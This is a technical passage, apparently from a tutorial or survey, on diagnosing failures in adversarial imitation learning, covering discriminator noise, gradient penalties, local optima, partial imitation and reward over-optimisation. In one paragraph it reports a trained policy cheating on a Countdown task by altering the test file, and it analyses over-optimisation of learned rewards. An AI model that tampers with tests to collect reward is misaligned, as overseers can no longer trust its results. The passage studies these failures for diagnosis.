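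The plots also combine two sources of variation. A paused policy still starts from different positions and samples different actions, so its runs would earn different rewards even from a frozen discriminator. A version that scores the same behaviour every time avoids this:

1. Pause the policy and record a few hundred samples of its behaviour. Keep them out of the discriminator's training data.
2. Continue training the discriminator on fresh samples from the paused policy, with the usual batch size and learning rate.
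3. Save a copy of the discriminator after every few updates, and score the recorded samples with each copy.
4. Subtract each copy's average score, since a shift that affects every sample equally does not change GRPO's advantages.
5. Compare how much one sample's score varies between copies with how much the scores of different samples vary within a copy.

If the two amounts are similar, each round will undo much of what the policy learned in the previous one. Step 4 needs care in control tasks with variable episode lengths, where a uniform shift can cause survival or termination bias.

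The pause should last only about as many discriminator updates as normally happen over a few rounds, because a long pause measures saturation instead of noise. In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues retrained the discriminator against a paused policy. It reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, while its scores for the policy fell to zero.

The other faults need different comparisons.

| Fault | Keep the same | Change | Sign of trouble |
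|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps between similar behaviours | The discriminator | The behaviour, very slightly | Trivial changes move the reward as much as the difference between good and bad attempts |
| Arbitrary away from the data | The training data | The discriminator's random starting weights | The copies agree on familiar samples but not on samples from the next policy |
| Changes between updates | The policy and the scored samples | The number of discriminator updates | The same samples keep changing rank |

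Diwan and colleagues tried a version of the comparison in the table's top row. They added increasing amounts of noise to the demonstrations and recorded the discriminator's scores. The average score fell with distance from the demonstrations, as it should, but at every distance the standard deviation was large compared with the mean.

Some of that spread may be legitimate, because a random change to the 105 numbers in each state could produce anything from a slightly bent elbow to a physically impossible pose. Changing the policy's actions slightly and simulating the result would limit the test to movements the robot can make. For a language model, the equivalent is to reword an answer without changing its meaning.

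### Why a value network makes sharp rewards worse

Many robot systems train a value network, which predicts the total future reward after a given action, and use the slope of this prediction to improve the policy. This method lets them learn off-policy, meaning from stored experience of earlier policies, so they need much less practice. It also makes them more sensitive to jagged rewards.

Blondé and colleagues describe a cascade that starts when the discriminator overfits and produces narrow peaks in the reward around the demonstrations. Adding up the rewards over a whole run dilutes a single peak, but a value network trains on the next reward plus its own prediction for the following step, so the peak passes into its predictions with little dilution. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, then settles on the peak.

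They argue that the reward therefore has to be locally Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz with constant k if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs. With k = 1, two states 0.01 apart can differ in score by at most 0.01. Locally Lipschitz means that the condition holds in a neighbourhood of each point of interest, not necessarily everywhere with the same k. For a smooth function, it amounts to a limit on the slope.

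A limit on the reward's slope also limits the slope of the total future reward, but the limit can be loose. Let δ be the most the reward can change per unit change in the state, with the policy choosing the action. Let L be the most a small change in the state can grow in one step. After k steps the change has grown by at most L^k, so the total discounted reward can change by at most

δ(1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = δ/(1 − γL)

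if γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100δ when L = 1 and 10,000δ when L = 1.01. Slightly above that, there is no limit at all. The 2020 paper gives a tighter formula, which would mean about 7δ when L = 1, but its proof leaves out the cross terms when it squares a sum. A reward of δ times a state that never changes already reaches 100δ. Their broader point survives this correction, because small irregularities in the reward can still grow into large ones in the value. The correction also means that a smooth reward gives less protection than the paper's formula implies, especially for a robot on the verge of falling, where small differences grow quickly.

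### The gradient penalty, step by step

The usual way to limit the discriminator's slope is a gradient penalty, which researchers first developed for image generators. One update works as follows.

1. Take one state-action pair from the demonstrations and one from the policy.
2. Choose a random point on the straight line between them: x = u · x_policy + (1 − u) · x_demo, with u between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate how fast D changes as x changes. This gradient is with respect to the input, not the network's weights. Call its length g.
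4. Add λ(g − k)² to the discriminator's loss. Blondé and colleagues used λ = 10 and k = 1.
5. Update the discriminator's weights to reduce the total loss.

A slope of 5 gets a penalty of 10 × (5 − 1)² = 160, while a slope of 1.2 gets 0.4. A flat discriminator gets a penalty of 10, because this version penalises slopes below 1 as well as above it. Blondé and colleagues got similar results when they penalised only slopes above 1, so the benefit seems to come from preventing steep slopes.

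They also compared places to apply the penalty. On the harder tasks, applying it along lines between policy samples and demonstrations gave higher and steadier returns than applying it at random points scattered around either set. They suggest that this smooths the reward along the path the policy has to follow, including the gap where neither set has any data. However, the comparison put the scattered points at a disadvantage. They had a variance of 10 in each direction, while the observations were limited to between −5 and 5, so those penalties were hardly local.

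A penalty that limits the slope of D does not always limit the slope of the reward. The softplus reward, −log(1 − D), changes 1/(1 − D) times as fast as D, which is twice as fast at D = 0.5 and 100 times as fast at D = 0.99. Using D itself as the reward avoids this amplification. The penalty also does not directly limit how much the reward changes between updates. Because words cannot be averaged, a language-model discriminator would need the penalty applied to its internal representations of the text.

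Blondé and colleagues found the penalty indispensable in off-policy training. Policies trained with it came close to expert performance, while those trained without it earned hardly any reward. Without the penalty, spectral normalisation helped slightly on two of three tasks, and adding label smoothing helped more, but both versions still performed far worse than the expert. The result did not hold in on-policy training, where each update uses only fresh experience. Policies for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, reached their best performance sooner without the penalty, although it helped on three others, including the humanoid. This pattern fits the researchers' view that the value network is the weak point.

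### What the large sweep found about regularisers

Orsini and colleagues disagreed that the penalty was necessary. Their sweep also compared seven ways of regularising the discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer to limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change, did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, performing about as well as two ordinary techniques from supervised learning: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

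Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with no explicit regulariser on the four easiest robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), where Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty essential. The discriminator's learning rate most likely explains the difference. Without regularisation, the best rate was one millionth, between 100 and 300 times lower than the policy's. With the gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, the learning rate mattered much less. Blondé and colleagues used a single configuration, whereas Orsini and colleagues reported roughly the performance to expect after trying 13 random configurations. A regulariser may therefore be unnecessary after careful tuning but still useful because it makes tuning easier.

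Dropout and weight decay needed unusually strong settings. Dropout worked best when it removed half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden activations, and weight decay worked best with a coefficient of 10, far above the usual values. Someone who tried either technique with the defaults from supervised learning could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

Regularisation mattered more on the humanoid, on tasks with a simulated hand, and with human demonstrations, which seem easier to overfit. On the two human-demonstration tasks, the best method was a loss that treats the policy's samples as unlabelled, since some may already be as good as the expert's. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better there. Doubling the number of discriminator batches slightly improved results on the hand tasks, so a lower learning rate does not require fewer updates.

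Input scale often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm. Rescaling each observation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 helped a lot on some tasks and hurt on others, and on Ant its effect depended strongly on the regulariser. This makes sense for methods that limit the discriminator's slope, because the slope depends on the units of the input. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the same discriminator's slope with respect to that distance 100 times smaller.

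In the journal version of their paper, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, only less directly. On this view, the two studies agree that the discriminator must not become too sharp and differ only on how to prevent this. The reply is plausible, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser. But they did not report the discriminators' slopes in their sweep, so their results cannot confirm that smoothness explains the good performance. Blondé and colleagues did find that policies performed better when the discriminator stayed within the slope limit more consistently.

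Later evidence is more limited. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation of the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, while applying it to the value network made no noticeable difference. The paper presents this as an observation rather than the result of a controlled test. For a new control task, spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty is a sensible default, and the discriminator's learning rate is among the first settings worth tuning.

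### When one reward is enormous

Some runs fail abruptly because a few rewards become extremely large. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared deterministic policies with stochastic ones, which sample actions from a learned distribution. The researchers ran each algorithm 11 times on three simulated robots with the softplus reward. More than 36% of the deterministic runs diverged, usually near the start. All the stochastic runs converged, but they needed about ten times as much practice.

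They trace the failures to the reward formula. If a deterministic policy misses the expert's action, an ideal discriminator outputs 1 for the expert's action, and the reward −log(1 − D) is infinite. They prove that the gradient can grow without limit as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. The proof treats a deterministic policy as an ever-narrower bell curve, but the three algorithms they tested update the policy through a value network. Their experiment is therefore more convincing than the theorem. In it, capping the reward at 5 greatly reduced the number of failed runs and kept most of the speed advantage.

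The log-ratio reward reaches a given size only at a higher D than softplus does, but the difference is tiny. Softplus reaches 5 at D = 0.99326 and the log-ratio at D = 0.99331. They also argue that this difference makes the log-ratio safer, but it is unlikely to be the reason if switching to the log-ratio stabilises training.

A cap limits the damage from any one sample, but it doesn't make the reward smoother below the cap. Fanconi and colleagues found that clipping made little difference for language models, which generate words by random sampling. This is consistent with clipping mainly helping deterministic policies. A quick check is to log the largest reward in each batch alongside the size of the policy's gradient. If both jump together, a cap is worth trying before changing the discriminator.

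### A fixed reward based on distance

Diwan and colleagues' alternative, Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR), removes the discriminator. It first trains a network on the demonstrations alone:

1. Take a recorded movement from one state to the next and add random noise to it. The amount of noise varies over 50 levels, from barely noticeable to very large.
2. Train the network so that the slope of its output points from the noisy movement back towards the original.
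3. Freeze the network and use its output, called the energy, as the reward. With the sign they chose, it is higher for movements closer to the demonstrations.

The large noise levels give the network training data far from the demonstrations, where a discriminator's output would be arbitrary. Training does not use the policy's behaviour, so the reward cannot change in response to it.

The table compares NEAR with AMP over five training runs each. Pose error is the average distance in metres between the robot's body and the expert's, after aligning the two movements in time. Smoothness is measured by spectral arc length, and closer to the expert's value is better.

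| Motion (number of recordings) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
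| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions, but AMP had the lower pose error on four. AMP's advantage was largest on the two motions with only one recording each. Diwan and colleagues explain that so little data makes NEAR's task difficult, because it has to model the whole distribution of expert movements, while a discriminator only has to classify.

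More surprisingly, NEAR's pose error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions, although a fixed, smooth reward should make training more repeatable. The figures also come from the 20 highest-reward episodes of each run, so they may hide failures. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods work so well despite the noise, and suggest that the discriminator's constantly changing inputs may keep it from becoming perfect. A run that does poorly on the noise tests is therefore worth investigating, but its policy may still be good.

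NEAR's reward also changes somewhat during training. It starts as the energy for the largest noise level, moves to a smaller level when the policy's return has risen enough, and moves back if the return falls. One network serves every level, and its output is divided by the amount of noise, so each switch to a smaller level multiplies the energy by about 1.17 without changing its shape. This may be why switching made no significant difference on walking or running. At the smaller noise levels, the return often dropped just after a switch, which brought back some of the instability the method was meant to avoid.

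Another option is to keep the adversarial training but use a smoother discriminator. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang et al., 2024) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The model denoises each state-action pair twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "policy", and the difference between the two errors becomes the log-odds. Plots of the learned reward looked smoother than those from Ho and Ermon's method, and the policies matched or beat earlier methods on a range of control tasks. But the discriminator still trains alongside the policy, so its scores can shift between updates. The method also estimates each error from a single random draw of noise, so the same behaviour can get different rewards even from a frozen discriminator. Scoring each sample several times would show how large this effect is,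 and averaging the scores would reduce it, though this takes more computation.

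## Finding out whether the policy is stuck in a local optimum

A policy can stop improving even when the discriminator scores every behaviour correctly and consistently. A high score for a better behaviour affects training only when the policy produces that behaviour. If the policy almost never does, it has no way to learn that the better behaviour gets a higher score.

### A high reward that the policy rarely collects

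Suppose half the demonstrations show behaviour A and half show B, but the policy chooses B only once in 1,000 tries. The ideal discriminator gives B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.001) = 0.998 and A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.999) = 0.33. Both scores are right, and they clearly favour B. But the probability that a GRPO group of eight samples contains at least one B is

1 − 0.999^8 = 0.008

In the other 99.2% of groups, every sample is an A with a reward of 0.33, so every advantage is zero. When a group contains a single B, the B has an advantage of +0.58 before any division by the standard deviation, and each A has −0.08. That update goes in the right direction, but it occurs in only about one group in 125.

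Progress is slowest at the start, because the average push towards B is proportional to how often the policy already chooses it. With plain policy-gradient updates, raising B's share from 0.1% to 1% takes about nine times as many updates as raising it from 1% to 10%.

A better discriminator would hardly help, since B's score is already within 0.002 of the maximum. The log-ratio mapping widens the gap between the two rewards from 0.66 to 6.9, but this helps only in groups that contain a B, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that benefit.

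In a real run, the A samples would get slightly different scores, so few groups would have exactly equal rewards. The policy would keep learning to prefer some versions of A over others, and the training curves could look healthy even if the policy still produced no B samples.

The policy in this example is on a plateau, since any increase in B's share would raise its average reward. A robot policy that samples its actions from a bell curve can be in a true local optimum. In the earlier obstacle example, half the demonstrators pass on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). If the policy's steering is centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then +1 is more than six standard deviations away, so the policy practically never samples it, and a small move to the right takes the robot closer to the obstacle.

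Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often an update overlooks a rare kind of good answer. They studied right-or-wrong rewards from a verifier. Let μ be the probability of a right answer and τ the probability of a right answer of the rare kind. A group of N answers produces an update, but contains no example of the rare kind, with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

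With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare kind. Intermediate sizes are the riskiest, because raising the probability of the right answers in the group can lower the probability of right answers outside it. In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000, the total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions.

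Unlike a verifier, a retrained discriminator raises the score of a demonstrated behaviour as the policy produces it less often, but the policy can learn from the higher score only if it samples that behaviour.

### When retraining frees the policy

Retraining works well if the policy still tries the alternative fairly often. Damani and colleagues saw this on the version of Countdown where the policy can cheat by altering the test file. Cheating became more common around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. They suggest the discriminator had learned to recognise cheating as typical of the policy. Honest solutions were presumably still common enough in the policy's samples to earn more reward and replace cheating.

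If the policy never samples an alternative, retraining can leave it with a partial solution. Suppose the demonstrations contain A, B and C in equal shares, and the policy chooses A 98% of the time, B 2% and C never. The ideal scores are 0.25 for A and 0.94 for B, so the policy shifts towards B. Once it chooses A and B equally often, both score 0.4 and the updates stop. The policy still never samples C, which would score 1.

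The value at which the scores level off can indicate how much of the demonstrated behaviour the policy is missing. If the policy reproduces a share c of the demonstrations in the right proportions and leaves out the rest, an ideal discriminator gives every sample from the policy a score of c/(1 + c). This is 0.5 for full coverage, 0.4 for two thirds and 0.33 for half. A real discriminator also reacts to small differences in style, which lower the scores further, so a level below 0.5 is a reason to look for missing behaviours but not proof of them.

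Retraining can also drive the policy from one partial solution to another. If an update gate pauses the discriminator while B has a score of 0.998, the policy can go from almost all A to almost all B before that score changes. When the discriminator resumes training, A has the high score but the policy rarely samples it. The average reward may look much the same before and after the switch. Counting the behaviours at several checkpoints would reveal the switch, because the checkpoints together would cover both A and B even though no single checkpoint would. Smaller policy updates or more frequent discriminator updates should help.

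In the steering example, the discriminator has no data at first on the actions between left and right. A smooth discriminator may give them scores between 0.33 and 1, creating a slope that leads the policy towards the right-hand route. But once the policy follows this slope and starts hitting the obstacle, the discriminator learns that these actions never occur in demonstrations and lowers their scores. The policy may then return to the left.

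### Robots that repeat part of a motion

In robotics, this problem often appears as partial imitation, where the robot repeats the easy part of a demonstrated motion. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) treat it as a form of mode collapse. They taught four motions to Solo 8, a small four-legged robot. For the demonstrations, a person carried the unpowered robot through each motion 20 times while motion capture tracked its body. The recordings did not include joint movements, and the robot might not have been able to reproduce the motions exactly.

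They made two changes to discourage partial imitation. The first was a Wasserstein loss, which trains the discriminator to minimise

E_policy[D(x)] − E_demo[D(x)]

Here D can be any number rather than a probability. Penalties on the discriminator's weights and slope keep its output from growing too steep. The score does not level off near 0 or 1, so a poor attempt can still score higher than a worse one. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before using them as rewards. They also added a large penalty for falling, to counter termination bias.

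The paper compares this with a least-squares loss, which trains D to output 1 for demonstrations and −1 for the policy. The reward is then max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²), which is zero whenever D is −1 or lower. The table shows the distance between the robot's motion and the demonstrations after aligning them in time. Lower is better, but distances for different motions are not comparable.

| Motion | Wasserstein | Least squares | Standing still |
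|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Stand on hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

The Wasserstein and least-squares losses both worked on the two easier motions. Only the Wasserstein loss worked on the harder ones, and the least-squares policy did worse at standing up than a robot that never moved.

This doesn't establish that the Wasserstein loss frees policies from local optima. Li and colleagues' plots show that the least-squares reward for the backflip was nearly uniform across heights and rotation speeds, so the policy may have failed because of reward collapse. The two versions also used different reward scaling and separately tuned learning rates. *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither a standard Wasserstein loss nor a gradient penalty made it noticeably more stable to train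 a collection of varied walking policies.

The second change was to give the discriminator a longer window of consecutive frames. If a robot keeps crouching as if about to flip, each pair of neighbouring frames may resemble a demonstration. Over 16 frames, about a quarter of a recorded backflip, the real motion would have progressed past the crouch, so a discriminator with the longer window can tell the two apart.

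The evidence for longer windows is mixed. Li and colleagues compared windows of 2, 4 and 8 frames, using demonstrations from a simulated expert. When the robot had to stand up, longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the final result. The effect on the backflip was weaker. With the hand-carried demonstrations there was no clear pattern, and a longer window sometimes made the policy fail at a motion it could learn with a shorter one. A longer window also makes it easier for the discriminator to distinguish everything the policy does from the demonstrations, which can bring back saturation.

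### Discontinuous rewards

A policy can also learn a good behaviour and then lose it. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies this in a simulated auction. The auction's rules set the rewards, so the experiment shows what a sudden drop in reward can do to a policy gradient without discriminator errors.

The policy bids in five auctions per episode against an opponent that always bids 5. If it loses them all, it earns nothing. A winning bid costs its own amount, so the best bids are just above 5. The policy's bids start around 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it should learn to lower them. But an update can lower them too far. If the average bid falls to 3 and the standard deviation is still 0.5, a winning bid has to be at least four standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.8% of 250-bid batches contain one. In the simplest policy-gradient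 method, a batch in which every episode earns zero leaves the policy unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds. With a fixed learning rate, the simplest method improved briefly and then collapsed in all three runs at one setting. When they capped the size of each update, all three runs kept a high reward at every setting tested. Replacing the network's output function with a smoother one also prevented collapse at some learning rates.

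Neither measure reliably protected policies trained with a value network. With both in place, two of three runs still collapsed at one setting and all three at another. Near the collapse of one run without these measures, the researchers compared the value network's predictions with estimates of the true values. Bids just above 5 were worth about 15 and bids below 5 about 10, but the network valued them at about −5 and 0. It had reversed their order, so it was steering the policy towards losing bids. Smaller updates would slow this down but not correct it.

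An adversarial reward can have similar drops. Multiplying D by a verifier's result creates one because a small change can make an answer fail verification and earn zero. Clipping can create a flat region next to a slope. But the auction networks were tiny and no discriminator was retraining alongside them, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in adversarial training.

### Is the policy stuck, or is the reward wrong?

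A policy may also settle on a poor behaviour because that behaviour earns the most reward. One example is looping to collect positive rewards. Yu and colleagues describe another, in which a discriminator trained on a few demonstrated gaits gives low rewards to other good gaits. In these cases the policy has found, or is heading for, the global optimum of a biased reward, and more exploration would only help it get there faster.

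To distinguish the two, compare the total reward of the stuck behaviour with that of a good one:

1. Freeze the current discriminator.
2. Collect some good runs that the robot or model can actually produce. They could come from an earlier checkpoint, another policy or a hand-written controller.
3. Add up the reward for each run exactly as in training, including discounting and anything added at the end of an episode.
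4. Do the same for the stuck policy's runs.
5. Score some attempts that lie between the two behaviours.

If the good runs earn less reward than the policy's current runs, the reward needs fixing before anything else. If they earn more, the policy is failing to find them. In that case, if the rewards for intermediate attempts rise steadily towards the good behaviour, more sampling may be enough. If those rewards dip first, the policy is in a true local optimum and probably needs a different starting point.

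Recorded demonstrations are a poor substitute for the good runs in step 2, because the discriminator may have memorised them or may recognise them by details the policy cannot reproduce. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDM* that human motion transferred to a robot can include feet that slide on the floor or sink into it. They train a second policy to follow the recordings frame by frame in the simulator, and the discriminator compares the main policy with this one. Such a tracking policy would also be a good source of runs for the test.

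In *AMP* (2021), the paper that introduced Adversarial Motion Priors, a simulated character trained on a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling and never performed the flip. The reward could not be negative and episodes ended after a fall, so the character could collect reward just by staying upright. But a character that completes the flip also avoids falling and should score higher on each step, so a local optimum is a more likely explanation than a reward that favours shuffling. Peng (2025) also warns in *MimicKit* that AMP is more prone to local optima than frame-by-frame tracking, especially on very dynamic motions.

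*AMP* also reports that when the discriminator's inputs did not include velocities, the character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground when it should have rolled. Adding velocities reduced this behaviour. Before changing how the policy explores, it is therefore worth checking whether the discriminator can tell the stuck behaviour from the demonstrated one.

### Four checks

One can measure the variety of a policy's behaviour by drawing many samples for the same prompt or starting state and counting the distinct behaviours. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the number of samples must be about 3 divided by the behaviour's share of the policy's output. A behaviour with a 1% share needs about 300 samples and one with a 0.1% share needs about 3,000, so a group of eight samples reveals almost nothing about rare behaviours.

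A policy's outputs can be varied and still not match the range of behaviours in the demonstrations. To check this for stories, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 samples on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. They measured how varied the labels were and how far their frequencies differed from those of human stories. The method compares each feature separately, so it can miss unusual combinations.

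For motion, *MaskAdapt* (2026) matches the policy's movements to frames of the reference motion and calculates the entropy of the visits, scaled so that values near 1 mean broad coverage and values near 0 mean collapse. AMP scored 0.9124 on the paper's test. A policy can score this high and still miss much of the reference motion. With 100 reference frames, a policy that visited 67 equally often and never visited the other 33 would also score about 0.91. A list of the frames that the policy never reaches is more useful than the score alone.

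If runs with different random seeds settle on different partial behaviours, local optima are likely. If they all settle on the same one, the reward may be biased, or the runs may share a starting point that leads there. Language model runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, so changing the starting checkpoint is a stronger test than changing the seed. Because each run has its own discriminator, the runs should be compared using a measure that doesn't depend on any of the discriminators.

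Held-out demonstrations can reveal a neglected behaviour as well as memorisation. The test needs examples of each behaviour, with the discriminator's scores averaged separately for each. In the example with A and B, held-out demonstrations of B would score 0.998, while the policy's samples score 0.33. A large gap for only one behaviour suggests that the policy is neglecting it, while similar gaps for every behaviour suggest that the discriminator is saturated or relying on an irrelevant cue.

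### Remedies that change where the policy starts

A supervised warm start trains the policy to copy the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. This training heavily penalises leaving out a demonstrated behaviour, so the policy tends to give every demonstrated behaviour some probability. If the warm start raises B's share from 0.1% to 10%, the proportion of groups of eight that contain a B rises from 0.8% to 57%.

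The warm start can also teach the policy the wrong things. In Damani and colleagues' story experiment, supervised training made the stories less coherent, repetitive to the point of looping, and less like human ones in the features measured. Damani and colleagues skipped the warm start for bug fixing because the policy was meant to reason before answering and the human fixes came without reasoning. In control tasks, a warm start needs demonstrations that include actions, which motion recordings usually lack. Any benefit may also disappear once adversarial training begins, as it did in Orsini and colleagues' runs.

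Another option is to start episodes from states partway through a demonstration. Suppose a flip has ten stages and the policy gets each one right half the time. It completes the flip in about 0.1% of attempts from the beginning, about 3% from halfway through, and 50% from the last stage. The policy can therefore learn the landing first and the earlier stages later.

Starting episodes from demonstrated states requires a simulator that can be set to any state and demonstrations that record the full state. Li and colleagues could not use this method because their recordings had no joint positions. It also doesn't guarantee success. The *AMP* character started from demonstrated states and still failed to learn the front flip. Final tests should use the normal starting state, because a policy may learn to finish a motion it cannot begin. For a language model, the equivalent would be to supply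 the first part of a reference answer and let the policy complete it.

If the demonstrations have type labels, the policy and the discriminator can both receive them. In the A and B example, the policy would then be given the label B in half the episodes, and the discriminator would compare those episodes only with demonstrations of B. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) notes that this confines mode collapse to within each labelled class. The policy could still learn only one way of doing B, and somebody has to provide the labels.

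### Remedies that change how the policy explores

An entropy bonus is better at preventing narrowing than at reversing it. In the A and B example, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 raises B's effective advantage over A from 0.66 to 0.73, but the average update is still multiplied by B's tiny probability. A larger bonus raises B's advantage further but also makes bad behaviours more common, and Luo and colleagues showed that an entropy bonus can move the policy away from the expert's behaviour even after the policy has matched it.

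The effect of a KL penalty depends on how often its reference model chooses each option. If the reference chooses A and B equally often, the penalty discourages the policy from abandoning B, but if it chooses B once in 1,000 times, the penalty helps keep B rare. In the second case, with a coefficient of 1 and scores fixed at 0.998 for B and 0.33 for A, the best possible policy would choose B only 0.2% of the time. Damani and colleagues tested penalties in runs with a verifier and no discriminator. Stronger penalties kept stories somewhat more human-like but limited the gains in quality, and even the strongest worked less well than adding a discriminator. The researchers argue that the penalty acts on individual tokens, while properties such as style belong to the whole text.

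An exploration bonus directly rewards the policy for rare behaviour. Yu and colleagues divide behaviour into cells, for example by which of the robot's feet are touching the ground, and add a bonus of 1/(1 + p), where p is the share of visits that fall in the current cell. In the A and B example, the bonus would be 0.50 for A and almost 1 for B. The bonus never disappears, so it keeps biasing the policy towards variety, including behaviour that no demonstration contains. Yu and colleagues wanted more gaits than the demonstrations showed, but this bias is a drawback when the aim is to match the demonstrations.

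The most direct remedy is to sample more. In a simulation with groups of eight and right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that replacing groups with identical rewards gave the fastest learning but took 3.5 times as much sampling. In the A and B example, it would take an average of 125 groups to find one that contained a B. A discriminator's scores are also rarely identical, so the rule for replacing groups would have to check for a minimum spread of rewards or for more than one type of behaviour.

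Larger groups help less than they might seem to, because one group of 64 contains, on average, only as many examples of the missing behaviour as eight groups of eight. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO on a task where few groups contained useful differences. The error fell from 19.4% with groups of 4 to 4.4% with groups of 32, then rose to 5.6% with groups of 64. If the policy produces the missing behaviour less than once in several thousand samples, a warm start or a demonstrated starting state will usually be more efficient than waiting.

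## Distinguishing these failures from reward over-optimisation

A policy that over-optimises its reward keeps changing, and the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, whereas a policy at a local optimum stops improving. Researchers have studied over-optimisation mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model usually stays frozen during that training, while a discriminator keeps learning. This difference affects both how likely over-optimisation is and how it appears in the training logs.

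### The curve for a frozen reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward at many points in training, and human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Their experiment had four steps.

1. Sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and let the gold model choose the better answer in each pair.
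2. Train a smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
3. Freeze the smaller model and train a policy on its scores.
4. Score the policy's answers with the gold model as well, but keep those scores out of the training.

The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward:

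R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constant α governs the early gains and β the later losses. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72.

The table follows this example. Its learned reward is a straight line with a slope of 1 because Gao and colleagues found that learned rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

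| d | KL divergence | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the policy is no better than when it started, although its learned reward is the highest in the table. Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. In the example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

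Gao and colleagues trace the gap between learned and true reward mainly to two effects. The first is selection on noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is error. This slows the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. The second effect appears when the policy moves to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of that data but worse far beyond it. They think this second effect causes most of the decline. A discriminator has the same fault when it gives arbitrary scores to behaviour missing from both of its datasets. Because a frozen reward model is never retrained, its errors on unfamiliar answers are not corrected.

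In their experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, and did not raise the peak. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work has changed

The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. The slope of R becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the formula can't hold for very small changes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also needed a different formula, d(α − βd), for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

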